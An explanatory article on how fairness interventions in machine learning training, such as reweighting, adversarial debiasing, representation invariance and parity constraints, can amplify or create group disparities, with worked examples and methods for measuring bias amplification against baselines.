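# How fairness interventions in training can amplify social bias, and how to detect it in systems in use

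## Bias, fairness measures and what is changed in training

Machine learning models learn from past examples to predict an outcome or to produce text and images. Banks use them to judge loan applications, employers to sort résumés, and hospitals to pick out patients who need extra care. When the examples contain a social disparity, the model tends to learn it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose records show companies systematically favouring white men for board-level jobs. A model that fits those records well will also favour white men for those jobs.

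A fairness intervention is a change developers make to a model's training data, objective or feedback to reduce a disparity between groups. The groups differ in a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or nationality that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. These interventions often help, but sometimes they leave a system with a wider gap than it would otherwise have had, or with a new gap on a measure that nobody was monitoring. Detecting this requires a measure of the gap and a baseline to compare it with, and there are several options for each.

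### Measuring a disparity

Most fairness measures for yes-or-no predictions come from a confusion matrix, a table that compares predictions with actual outcomes. The one below is from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), for a model trained on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A lender might use such a prediction to decide who gets credit, so "predicted high" is the favourable decision here.

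| | Predicted high | Predicted low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with high income | 325 | 265 | 590 |
| Women with low income | 120 | 4,711 | 4,831 |
| Men with high income | 2,062 | 1,194 | 3,256 |
| Men with low income | 697 | 6,907 | 7,604 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Here, 11% of the women and 30% of the men are high earners. The true positive rate is the share of high earners whom the model identifies, 55% for women and 63% for men, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of low earners whom the model wrongly marks as high earners, 2.5% for women and 9.2% for men. Precision is the share of people marked as high earners who really are, 73% for women and 75% for men.

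Demographic parity requires the model to give the favourable decision to the same share of each group. This model gives it to 8% of women and 25% of men. The impact ratio, women's selection rate divided by men's, is 0.32, and US employment guidance treats anything under 0.8 as a warning sign. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires true positive and false positive rates to be equal across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

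If a model's scores are calibrated, about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of the outcome will have it, and this holds in each group separately. A yes-or-no prediction is a score with only two values, so here calibration would require women and men with the same prediction to be equally likely to earn more than $50,000. The precision figures show that this is nearly true for "high" predictions, but among people predicted "low", 5% of the women and 15% of the men earn more than $50,000.

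An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing anyone's outcome. The other measures all rely on the recorded label (the outcome written in the data), so errors in the label affect them.

### Why the measures conflict

No model can satisfy all of these measures if base rates differ and its predictions are imperfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the relation that ties them together. With p for the base rate,

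false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If precision is 75% and the true positive rate is 60% in both groups, the false positive rate is 2.5% for women, whose base rate is 11% (0.124 × 0.333 × 0.6), and 8.6% for men, whose base rate is 30% (0.429 × 0.333 × 0.6). This gap is due entirely to the difference in base rates.

The census experiment shows the same conflict when training pushes error rates to match. After Zhang and colleagues added an intervention for equalized odds, true positive rates were 55% for women and 57% for men, and false positive rates were 6.5% and 7.0%. Precision, however, diverged to 51% for women and 78% for men. The model also failed to meet demographic parity, still giving the favourable prediction to 12% of women and 22% of men. When error rates are equal, the group with a larger share of high earners gets positive predictions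 more often, unless the predictions carry no information.

This arithmetic was central to a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked through the groups' different reoffending rates. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also gave high-risk ratings to a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which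 widened the gap further.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general version for scores. It considers three conditions, which are calibration in each group, the same average score x in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score y in both groups for people who do not. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of positive cases, so p = px + (1 − p)y, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Even coming close to all three conditions takes nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, and the limit applies to human decision-makers as much as to software. An intervention that equalizes one measure will therefore often widen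 the gap between groups on another, which a critic can truthfully report.

### What developers change

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications. Of these, 123 describe methods that change the data before training, 212 describe methods that change the training itself, and 56 describe methods that correct the outputs afterwards. Some publications describe more than one type.

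The simplest change to the data is to drop the protected attribute. This is seldom enough, because other features act as proxies, as a postcode can for race. Kamiran and Calders call the discrimination that remains the redlining effect. Zhang and colleagues built a small artificial example in which the model receives a person's group, r (0 or 1), and a noisy measurement, u, of a hidden quantity that drives the outcome and tends to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training produced a prediction that rises with 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would still leave u, which is higher on average in group 1. Their model trained for demographic parity used roughly 0.6u − 0.6r, which subtracts group 1's average advantage from the measurement. The model can make this correction only because it still receives the group as an input.

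Reweighting keeps every record and changes how much each one counts in training. Kamiran and Calders give a person in group s with label c the weight

W(s, c) = P(S = s) × P(C = c) / P(S = s and C = c)

which is the share of such people that one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by their actual share. In their example, four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants got a job. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants succeeded, so one would expect 30% of the pool to be successful women. The actual share is 20%, and each successful woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Unsuccessful women get 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, each group counts as three successes and two failures. Developers can reach the same balance by duplicating and deleting records, or by relabelling the borderline cases. Other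 weights serve other aims: *FairBalance* (2021) divides the size of a group by the number of its members with a given label, which balances successes and failures within each group and aims at equalized odds.

Kamiran and Calders' weights push towards demographic parity even when a developer adopts them to fix unequal error rates. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, work out the effect for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. If group membership is one of the features, the weights shift each group's predicted log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p) by the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of the group's own base rate. This lowers predictions for the group with the higher base rate and raises them for the other group. The smaller group's predictions move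 further because the larger group contributes more to the overall rate.

Balanced data do not guarantee a balanced model. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that classifiers trained on corrected data still showed substantial unfairness, and they put the requirement into the objective instead. In simplified form, training looks for the model h with the lowest error whose gap between groups stays within a tolerance ε. An equivalent form turns the limit into a penalty:

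error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − ε)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for a violation. The algorithm raises λ while the gap exceeds ε, retrains the model with each example's penalties updated to match, and repeats. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all the rounds. The gap is a difference in selection rates for demographic parity, or in error rates for equalized odds. The objective does not specify how the gap should close, so approving fewer qualified men satisfies the limit as well as approving more qualified women.

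The census experiment used an adversary, a second model trained to guess the protected attribute from the first model's prediction. At each step, the adversary's weights change to improve its guess. The predictor's weights change to predict income better, but the update leaves out any component that would help the adversary and adds a push in the direction that hurts it. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also receives the recorded label, so the prediction helps it only by carrying information about sex that recorded income does not. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The method was also sensitive to how it was trained. Early runs often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until Zhang and colleagues increased the push against the adversary gradually over training.

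Language models need different methods, because free text has no single correct outcome to put in a confusion matrix. Some developers edit the training text, swapping "he" and "she" or other demographic terms so that each appears in the same contexts. Others train on human feedback, as OpenAI did in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People compare outputs, a reward model learns from their choices to score any output, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) lists two common variants: direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Constitutional AI replaces some human judgements with a model's critiques of its own outputs, based on a list of principles.

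OpenAI tested for bias by comparing the probabilities its model gave to "he" and "she" in sentences such as one about a mechanic who has finished a repair. Averages of such tests can mislead. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models prefer anti-stereotypical text on race and religion but stereotypical text on gender and profession, so an average near zero hides opposite biases. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) points out that the prejudices of the people who give feedback can also enter the reward model, and through it the language model.

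Corrections after training do not change the model. Hardt and colleagues take a trained model's score and set a separate cut-off for each group so that, for example, the true positive rates match. This requires the protected attribute at the time of decision. Anyone with access can measure the correction's effect by switching it off. To measure the effect of an intervention during training, someone has to train a baseline model, which is the same model trained on the same data without the intervention.

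### Amplified compared with what

Whether a model amplifies bias depends on what it is compared with, and people often leave this out of public arguments. For example, a lender's records might show that men's repayment rate is 5 percentage points higher than women's. Its loan officers used to approve men at a rate 15 points higher than women. A baseline model trained on the repayment records has an approval gap of 12 points, and a model trained with a fairness intervention has a gap of 8. The model with the intervention is more biased than its data, but less biased than the baseline model and the loan officers.

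Computer vision research usually measures bias amplification against the training data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the bias of a trained model relative to the bias in its training data, so a model that exactly reproduces a large disparity does not amplify it. The result also depends on whether the disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the census test data, the share of high earners is 19 percentage points higher among men than among women, while the baseline model's rate of favourable predictions is 17 points higher for men, a slightly smaller difference. The ratio, however, is larger in the predictions, since men are 2.8 times as likely as women to have a high income and 3.1 times as likely to be predicted to have one.

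Comparing a model with the human process it replaced requires a record of what people decided before the model was introduced. In Kamiran and Calders' employment bureau example, the labels are past decisions, so the data nearly match the human process. Where the labels record something else, such as repayment or rearrest, the data cannot be used in place of a record of the officials' decisions.

The effect of an intervention has to be measured against the baseline model. In the census experiment, the intervention cut the difference in false positive rates from 6.7 points in the baseline to 0.5, but widened the difference in precision from 2 points to 26.

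The baseline also has to be a good one. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared about a dozen methods with a carefully tuned baseline model on seven image datasets, and many did not reliably beat it. They also checked whether each group's error stayed at or below its baseline level, since a gap can narrow while a group becomes worse off. In one task, recognising wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, the baseline's accuracy differed between women and men by 6.8 points. The gap was 6.7 points with the intervention DFR, 5.9 with GapReg and 8.9 with FIS. Only FIS widened the gap and so amplified the disparity. DFR failed to remove the disparity, which is a reason to look for a better method, but did not amplify it.

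Ionescu and colleagues found that reweighting narrowed the gap in false negative rates between groups in one model and widened it in another. They used simulated data with a small group whose base rate was higher. Reweighting cut the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1 in a logistic regression. In a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions, it raised the gap from about 0.3 points to 4.3 and left the small group at a disadvantage.

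## How ordinary training exaggerates a bias in the data

A baseline model can be more biased than its training data, so some of the gap that remains after a fairness intervention may come from ordinary training.

Training can exaggerate a bias in the data even when the training has no flaw. Suppose that 67% of the cooking images in a dataset show women, and a model has to name the cook's gender from images that give no clue to it. If the model guesses "woman" 67% of the time, it will be wrong in 44% of cases (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.33 × 0.67). If it answers "woman" every time, it will be wrong in only 33%. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours always answering "woman", which raises the share of women from 67% in the data to 100% in the predictions.

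Most images do give some clue, and the exaggeration shrinks as the clues improve. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for two classes whose features follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose one class makes up 75% of the data. If the class averages are half a standard deviation apart, the formula implies that the most accurate possible classifier predicts the larger class 99% of the time. At a distance of one standard deviation the figure is 89%, and at two it is 79%. With classes of equal size there is no exaggeration. Removing this kind of amplification always reduces accuracy, because the classifier was already as accurate as the features allow.

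### Scoring the amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first score for bias amplification. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs with labels for the activity and for the person performing it. For an activity o and a group g, the bias score is

b(o, g) = images of o with g / images of o with any group

Amplification is this score in the model's predictions for new images minus the score in the training data. For example, women's share of cooking images was 0.67 in the training data and 0.84 in the predictions, an amplification of 0.17. The overall figure is the average amplification across activities or objects, measured for whichever group has more than half of the training images for each one. It was 0.050 for 212 activities in imSitu and 0.036 for 66 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes.

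Activities with a more lopsided gender split tended to show more amplification. Amplification averaged 0.072 for activities in which one gender had over 70% of the training images. For example, men's share of "tuning" images rose from 88% in the training data to 100% in the model's predictions. But only 46% of the activities showed any amplification, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular activity.

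*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this score can have the wrong sign when one group is much larger. The table uses counts from one of the paper's examples, with cooking as the task. The model identifies everyone's gender correctly but predicts cooking for every woman and no man.

| | Cooking | Not cooking | Share cooking | Predicted share cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
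| Men | 30 | 60 | 33% | 0% |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 67% | 100% |

Women were already twice as likely as men to be cooking, and the model has made the difference as large as it can be by reducing men's share of predicted cooking images to zero. The earlier score makes this look like a large reduction in bias. It counts cooking as a male activity because men appear in 30 of the 50 cooking images, so the drop in their share from 0.6 to zero gives an amplification of −0.6.

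The directional score looks at rates within each group instead. For each group and task it takes

Δ = P(predicted task | group) − P(task | group)

It keeps the sign of Δ if the group and the task occur together more often than chance, meaning P(group and task) > P(group) × P(task), and reverses the sign otherwise. The score is the average over all groups and tasks. In the table, women and cooking occur together in 17% of images, compared with 10% by chance, so their Δ of +0.33 keeps its sign. Men and cooking occur together less often than chance, so their Δ of −0.33 becomes +0.33. The average is 0.33, which correctly indicates a large amplification.

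This version measures attribute-to-task amplification, in which a person's gender affects the predicted activity. The reverse, task-to-attribute amplification, uses P(predicted group | task) − P(group | task) to measure how much the activity affects the predicted gender. It is zero in the example because the model predicts every gender correctly.

The two directions call for different repairs. In COCO, men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% to 83% by the earlier score. Wang and Russakovsky separated the directions and found that the model predicted a keyboard in only 0.20% of images of men, although 0.32% had one. It predicted "man" for 78% of the images with keyboards, when the true figure was 70%, so the problem lay in the gender predictions. Across the whole dataset, the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, although men appeared in 71.2%. Moving the cut-off for predicting "man"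 so that these shares matched reduced the earlier score's average from 0.040 to 0.001. A developer who doesn't need gender predictions can drop them, which removes task-to-attribute amplification.

Attribute-to-task amplification is the more relevant kind when a system grades or selects people. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English language learners, relates it to the model's errors. False positives (undeserved high scores) raise a group's rate of high scores, and false negatives (undeserved low scores) lower it. The gap between learners and other students therefore widens if the model produces more false positives for the other students and more false negatives for learners.

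### Weak features and easy signals

Some amplification can be removed without losing accuracy. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model in many small steps. Leino and colleagues found that it gives too much weight to weakly informative features when examples are scarce. If most of these features point towards the same class, the excess adds up and the model predicts that class too often. They tested this on artificial data with two equally common classes, one strong feature for each, and 1,000 weak features pointing towards the first class. Logistic regression predicted the first class about 74% of the time. In similar tests, the excess weight shrank as the training set grew.

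In another experiment, a neural network was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive". The two classes were almost equal in size, but the network predicted the slightly larger one 7.7 percentage points too often. Keeping only the features with the most influence on the output reduced the excess to 0.2 points, while accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. This measure compares classes, not social groups, so the excess becomes a social disparity only if the class or the weak features that point to it are associated with a group.

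Another cause is that a person's group may be easier to recognise than the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this with artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They randomly divided types of object into a positive and a negative class, then inverted the colours of some of the images, so that inverted and normal images formed the two groups. In one experiment they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones.

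Early in training, the network was accurate on images that fitted this pattern and mostly wrong on those that did not. Amplification was strongest at this stage, because inversion was an easy signal that quickly reduced the error. Amplification declined as the network learned to recognise the objects themselves, then rose slightly near the end.

Two more experiments support this explanation. When the network had to predict whether an image was inverted and the object served as the group, early training reduced the bias. Hall and colleagues then blended pairs of photographs, one determining the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The network reduced the bias when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when that photograph dominated. A hiring model could amplify bias in the same way, since a person's sex may be easier to infer from a résumé than their ability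 to do the job.

### Model size and training time

Networks of intermediate size amplified bias less than smaller or larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on the easiest signal, which in their tests was the group, while a large one can learn both signals and use the group to make its predictions more confident. Consistent with this, amplification and overconfidence rose together among the larger networks, though the overall relationship was weak. A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

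Once the training set passed a certain size, adding more data reduced amplification. Amplification was also low with very small training sets, possibly because the network had not yet learned the pattern. Tuning for accuracy did not minimise amplification. Accuracy was highest when weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, was set to little more than a third of the strength that minimised amplification. All these experiments used image classification with two classes and two artificial groups, so the best settings for other systems may differ.

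Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified neural network, in effect a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They compare a shared model, trained on everyone, with separate models for each group. Their measure is

amplification = error gap of the shared model / error gap of the separate models

If the separate models have average errors of 10 and 14, and the shared model has average errors of 9 and 15, the gap grows from 4 to 6, and the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

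The ratio can exceed 1 even if the groups are equally large and no feature is misleadingly associated with either. In the tests, this happened mainly when the model had more parameters than training examples, and the ratio was highest when the number of features was close to the number of examples. Smaller models usually had ratios below 1. For a large model, a weaker penalty or longer training increased the ratio.

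This result and the image experiments, where amplification was strongest early on, use different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. At the start of training, the shared and separate models have all learned very little, so their error gaps are similar and the ratio is close to 1. Even then, a network can exaggerate the pattern in its data. The theory also assumes normally distributed features and a linear model, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the size of the effect. Developers can measure amplification at several penalties and stopping points before they choose which to use.

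### Balanced labels and uncertain baselines

Amplification can persist after the labels are balanced, and the directional score may not detect it. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, selected 6,156 COCO images in which men and women appeared equally often with each of 12 objects. They covered more and more of each person and trained networks to predict gender from the rest of the image. One network increasingly used objects outside the labelled set, such as skis. The background's contribution to its gender predictions rose from 46% to 49%, but the directional score stayed at zero because the labels contained no correlation to amplify.

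Their own score, DPA, uses a second model to guess the task from the group, or the group from the task. It compares how well this works with the true labels and with the first model's predictions:

DPA = (success with predictions − success with true labels) / (sum of the two)

In the experiment it rose from 0.02 to 0.10. Tokas and colleagues point out that DPA is less suitable for hiring. If 200 men and 100 women apply and a company hires a quarter of each, the data is unbiased under the directional score but biased under DPA, because the numbers of men and women are unequal.

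Whether a system that generates text or images amplifies bias also depends on how people use it and on the baseline its output is compared with. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in steps. A model trained on digits with coloured backgrounds reproduced the link between digit and colour less often than it occurred in the training data when the model used few steps, and more often when it used many. Men's share of Stable Diffusion's portraits of lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on the number of steps. Roos and colleagues did not call this amplification, because the training captions are more detailed than the short prompts and do not provide a simple baseline.

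Wang and Russakovsky got opposite results from the same outputs by changing the baseline. They had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Task-to-attribute amplification was 0.14 when measured against equal use of "he" and "she", 0.04 against Wikipedia, and −0.13 against US employment statistics.

Even a comparison with the training text can leave the source of a bias uncertain. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a language model for medical notes. Of the model's statistically significant associations with demographic groups, 65.6% contradicted the training text, as did 80% of those for Black patients. The audit attributes most of the bias to the model itself. But ClinicalBERT was built on a general language model, and some of the associations may come from that model's training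 text.

### When matching the data counts as success

A large disparity between groups can exist even when the amplification score is zero. Wang and Russakovsky applied the directional score to COMPAS, a criminal risk assessment tool, and compared two racial groups. Amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk", but the groups' false positive rates differed widely at every realistic cut-off.

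When groups reoffend at different rates, a model can have zero amplification and still have unequal false positive rates. Among the defendants, 51% of Black and 39% of white people reoffended. If a model rates those same shares as high risk, its amplification is zero. If it also identifies 65% of the reoffenders in each group, its false positive rate is 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

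A model that predicted every recorded label correctly would have zero amplification, even though it would reproduce any errors in the arrest records behind those labels. Hall and colleagues add that if one group receives the favourable outcome more often in the data, a model with zero amplification cannot achieve demographic parity. An intervention that achieves parity then has to produce negative amplification.

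A more recent test did find amplification in the COMPAS data, using a different comparison. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, trained a logistic regression to reproduce the COMPAS ratings, counting scores of six to ten as high risk. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk by COMPAS and 2.66 times as likely to be rated high risk by the regression. If each new model were trained on the previous one's ratings, the gap could grow further.

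This is compatible with the earlier finding, which compared COMPAS with recorded reoffending, whereas Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared COMPAS with a regression trained to imitate it. They infer that COMPAS probably amplifies the bias in its own training data by at least as much, but their test cannot establish this because the regression learned from COMPAS's ratings, not from the data used to build COMPAS.

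## How equal outcomes and hidden group membership can create new errors

When groups have different base rates, an intervention that enforces demographic parity causes errors, however good the model is.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in group A, of whom 500 would repay, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 250 would repay. A perfect classifier approves exactly the 750 who would repay, so the approval rates are 50% and 25%. To equalize the rates without changing the total number of loans, the lender has to approve 375 people in each group.

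| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 250 |
| Approved | 375 | 375 |
| Would repay but rejected | 125 | 0 |
| Would not repay but approved | 0 | 125 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 16.7% |
| Error rate | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The perfect classifier satisfied equalized odds, but the version adjusted for demographic parity does not. A creditworthy applicant now has a 75% chance of a loan in group A and a 100% chance in group B. When Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, they objected that demographic parity can rule out even a model that is always right.

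The two error rates add up to 0.25, which is also the difference between the base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no classifier with demographic parity can do better. If a group's selection rate differs from its base rate, at least that share of the group gets the wrong decision. With the same selection rate s in both groups,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |0.5 − s| + |s − 0.25| ≥ 0.25

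Any s between 25% and 50% reaches this minimum, and the choice of s only affects how the errors are split between the groups. At 50%, 250 people in group B get loans they will not repay. At 25%, the lender turns away 250 good applicants in group A. For any s, at least one group has an error rate of at least half the gap in base rates.

### The pull of the majority

When one group is larger, training for accuracy tends to set the shared selection rate at that group's base rate. Suppose group A has 900 people and group B has 100, with base rates of 50% and 25% as before. Selecting half of each group produces 25 errors, all in group B. Selecting a quarter of each produces 225 errors, all in group A. The most accurate shared rate is therefore 50%, which gives group B an error rate of 25%.

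Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, proved that training for demographic parity pushes every group's selection rate toward the majority's base rate when one group makes up more than half of the data, the features fully determine the label, and the model is flexible enough. If training allows a tolerance of ε on their measure of the gap between groups, every group's selection rate stays within (1/2 + 1/(4δ)) × ε of the majority's base rate, where the majority's share of the data is 1/2 + δ. This bound is about 1.1ε for a majority of 90% but 25.5ε for a majority of 51%, so it is too loose to be of much use when groups are nearly equal in size.

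In the lending example, the errors for the minority are approvals of applicants who cannot repay. If the majority had the lower base rate, the errors would be wrongful rejections. With 25% of the majority and 50% of the minority able to repay, the lender would reject half of the minority applicants who could repay. Lei and colleagues reduced this pull toward the majority by training for the worst case over a range of group proportions, so that the model could not rely on one group being the majority.

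### Removing group membership from the model

A neural network turns each person's features into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its score from that list. Some interventions go further than equalizing selection rates and try to remove every trace of group membership from the representation. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that this can create new bias. Many developers take this approach because they reason that a model cannot discriminate between groups it cannot tell apart.

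They distinguish two aims. Marginal invariance means that the representation has the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance means that it has the same distribution among people with the same label. In a hospital, marginal invariance would make women as a whole look like men as a whole, while class-conditional invariance would make sick women look like sick men and healthy women look like healthy men. Four propositions follow:

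1. Marginal invariance produces demographic parity, because the score depends only on the representation.
2. If base rates differ, marginal invariance limits accuracy, because the error bound for demographic parity applies.
3. Class-conditional invariance produces equalized odds.
4. Class-conditional invariance survives a change in the groups' base rates, and marginal invariance does not.

The fourth proposition assumes that neither the model nor the features of sick and healthy people in each group change. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. If half of each group is sick, the model flags 50% of each group. If the disease then becomes rarer among women and only 25% of them are sick, the model flags 35% of women (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2). This breaks demographic parity, but the true and false positive rates are still equal across groups.

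Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal base rates and evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. Under marginal invariance, the gap in selection rates rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the gap in selection rates rose from 0.01 to 0.32, while the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

Their main experiments compared both kinds of invariance with a baseline model on five sets of records and two chest X-ray tasks, with three training runs for each. Adversarial training, the method in the earlier census experiment, failed to remove group membership from the X-ray models' representations. Given the representations of one woman and one man, a separate classifier still identified which was which about 95% of the time, compared with 98% for the baseline model's representations. Parikh and colleagues therefore used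 fair normalizing flows, which transform the data so that the groups' distributions overlap.

All the results in the table come from data with artificially altered base rates. Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate (women, in the X-ray tasks) in both the training and test data. In Adult, a census income dataset, this cut women's base rate from 11% to 6%, compared with 31% for men. In Dutch, a census dataset in which the outcome is a high-level occupation, women's base rate fell from 33% to 20%, compared with 62% for men.

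| Equalized-odds gap | Baseline model | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch (sex) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime (racial composition) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit (sex) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs (sex) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart (sex) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

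Marginal invariance widened the gap on four datasets but narrowed it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. Both results are consistent with the mathematical conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. Because of this conflict, marginal invariance must leave some gap, but that gap can be smaller than the baseline model's.

On the X-rays, a moderate intervention worked better than a strong one. For fluid in the lungs, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 at medium strength, then rose to 0.05 at the highest strength, while the gap in selection rates kept shrinking. The equalized-odds gap does not show which sex is worse off, but this pattern would be expected if the disadvantage had shifted from one sex to the other.

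The Dutch result is the most reliable evidence of harm. With the natural base rates, marginal invariance still left an equalized-odds gap of 0.27. The harm also appears at the common cut-off of 0.5, where the gap was 0.22 under marginal invariance and 0.06 in the baseline model. Marginal invariance also made the model worse at ranking people. The chance that it scored a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 0.90 to 0.71, but only to 0.89 under class-conditional invariance.

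The Adult result, by contrast, depends on the cut-off. The table uses one chosen to separate high and low earners as well as possible. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model with marginal invariance predicted a high income for very few people of either sex, so its gap was only 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the baseline model.

The case for class-conditional invariance is also less certain than the table suggests. The method widened the gap on Communities and Crime, where one subgroup had fewer than 80 records. On Adult, a run-by-run listing in the appendix gives gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the main results. The listed models may be different versions, because sex was much easier to recover from them within each income class.

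Class-conditional invariance has drawbacks even when it works. On the Adult dataset, the difference in precision between the sexes grew from 0.18 to 0.40. And if sick women in a hospital's data tend to have a milder form of a disease than sick men, forcing their representations to match makes the same score stand for different degrees of illness in women and men.

### Reaching parity through proxies

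Other interventions constrain only the model's decisions, not its representation. Developers often use the protected attribute to enforce parity during training but withhold it from the finished model, hoping to avoid treating people differently by race or sex. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) showed that such a model still treats people differently by using proxies for the attribute.

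Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer who had hired people purely on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women averaged 5, so the employer had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. When the researchers trained a model on these records with a parity constraint, it brought women's and men's hiring rates close together by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

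Without access to a person's sex, the model can raise women's hiring rate only by raising the scores of people who resemble women and lowering the scores of people who resemble men. This changes the order of candidates within each sex, and the women whose scores fall are those with features more typical of men.

The same thing happened with real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Admission rates for men and women were nearly equal, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features, such as country and area of interest, predicted an applicant's sex only slightly better than chance. Even so, the parity constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose other features were more typical of men.

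Using a separate cut-off for each group avoids this problem. The university can rank women and men in separate lists, using the same estimate of their chances, and take the highest-ranked people from each. Nobody then loses a place to a weaker candidate of the same sex. Lipton and colleagues proved that no other rule is more accurate at the same selection rates. In the admissions data, the proxy method could raise the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78 at most. Separate cut-offs raised it to about 1, and their accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of the proxy method.

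On two of five public datasets, the proxy method left a slightly wider gap between women and men than the baseline model did. The ratio of women's positive prediction rate to men's fell from 0.31 to 0.29 on the census income data and from 0.88 to 0.85 on the credit card default data. The method enforces parity only approximately, so it may not improve even the measure it targets.

Separate cut-offs may be illegal, however. As Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) note in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, a 1991 amendment to US employment law bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, even as a remedy for past inequality. Their experiments suggest that neural networks trained for parity often do something very similar to applying separate cut-offs, without an explicit rule.

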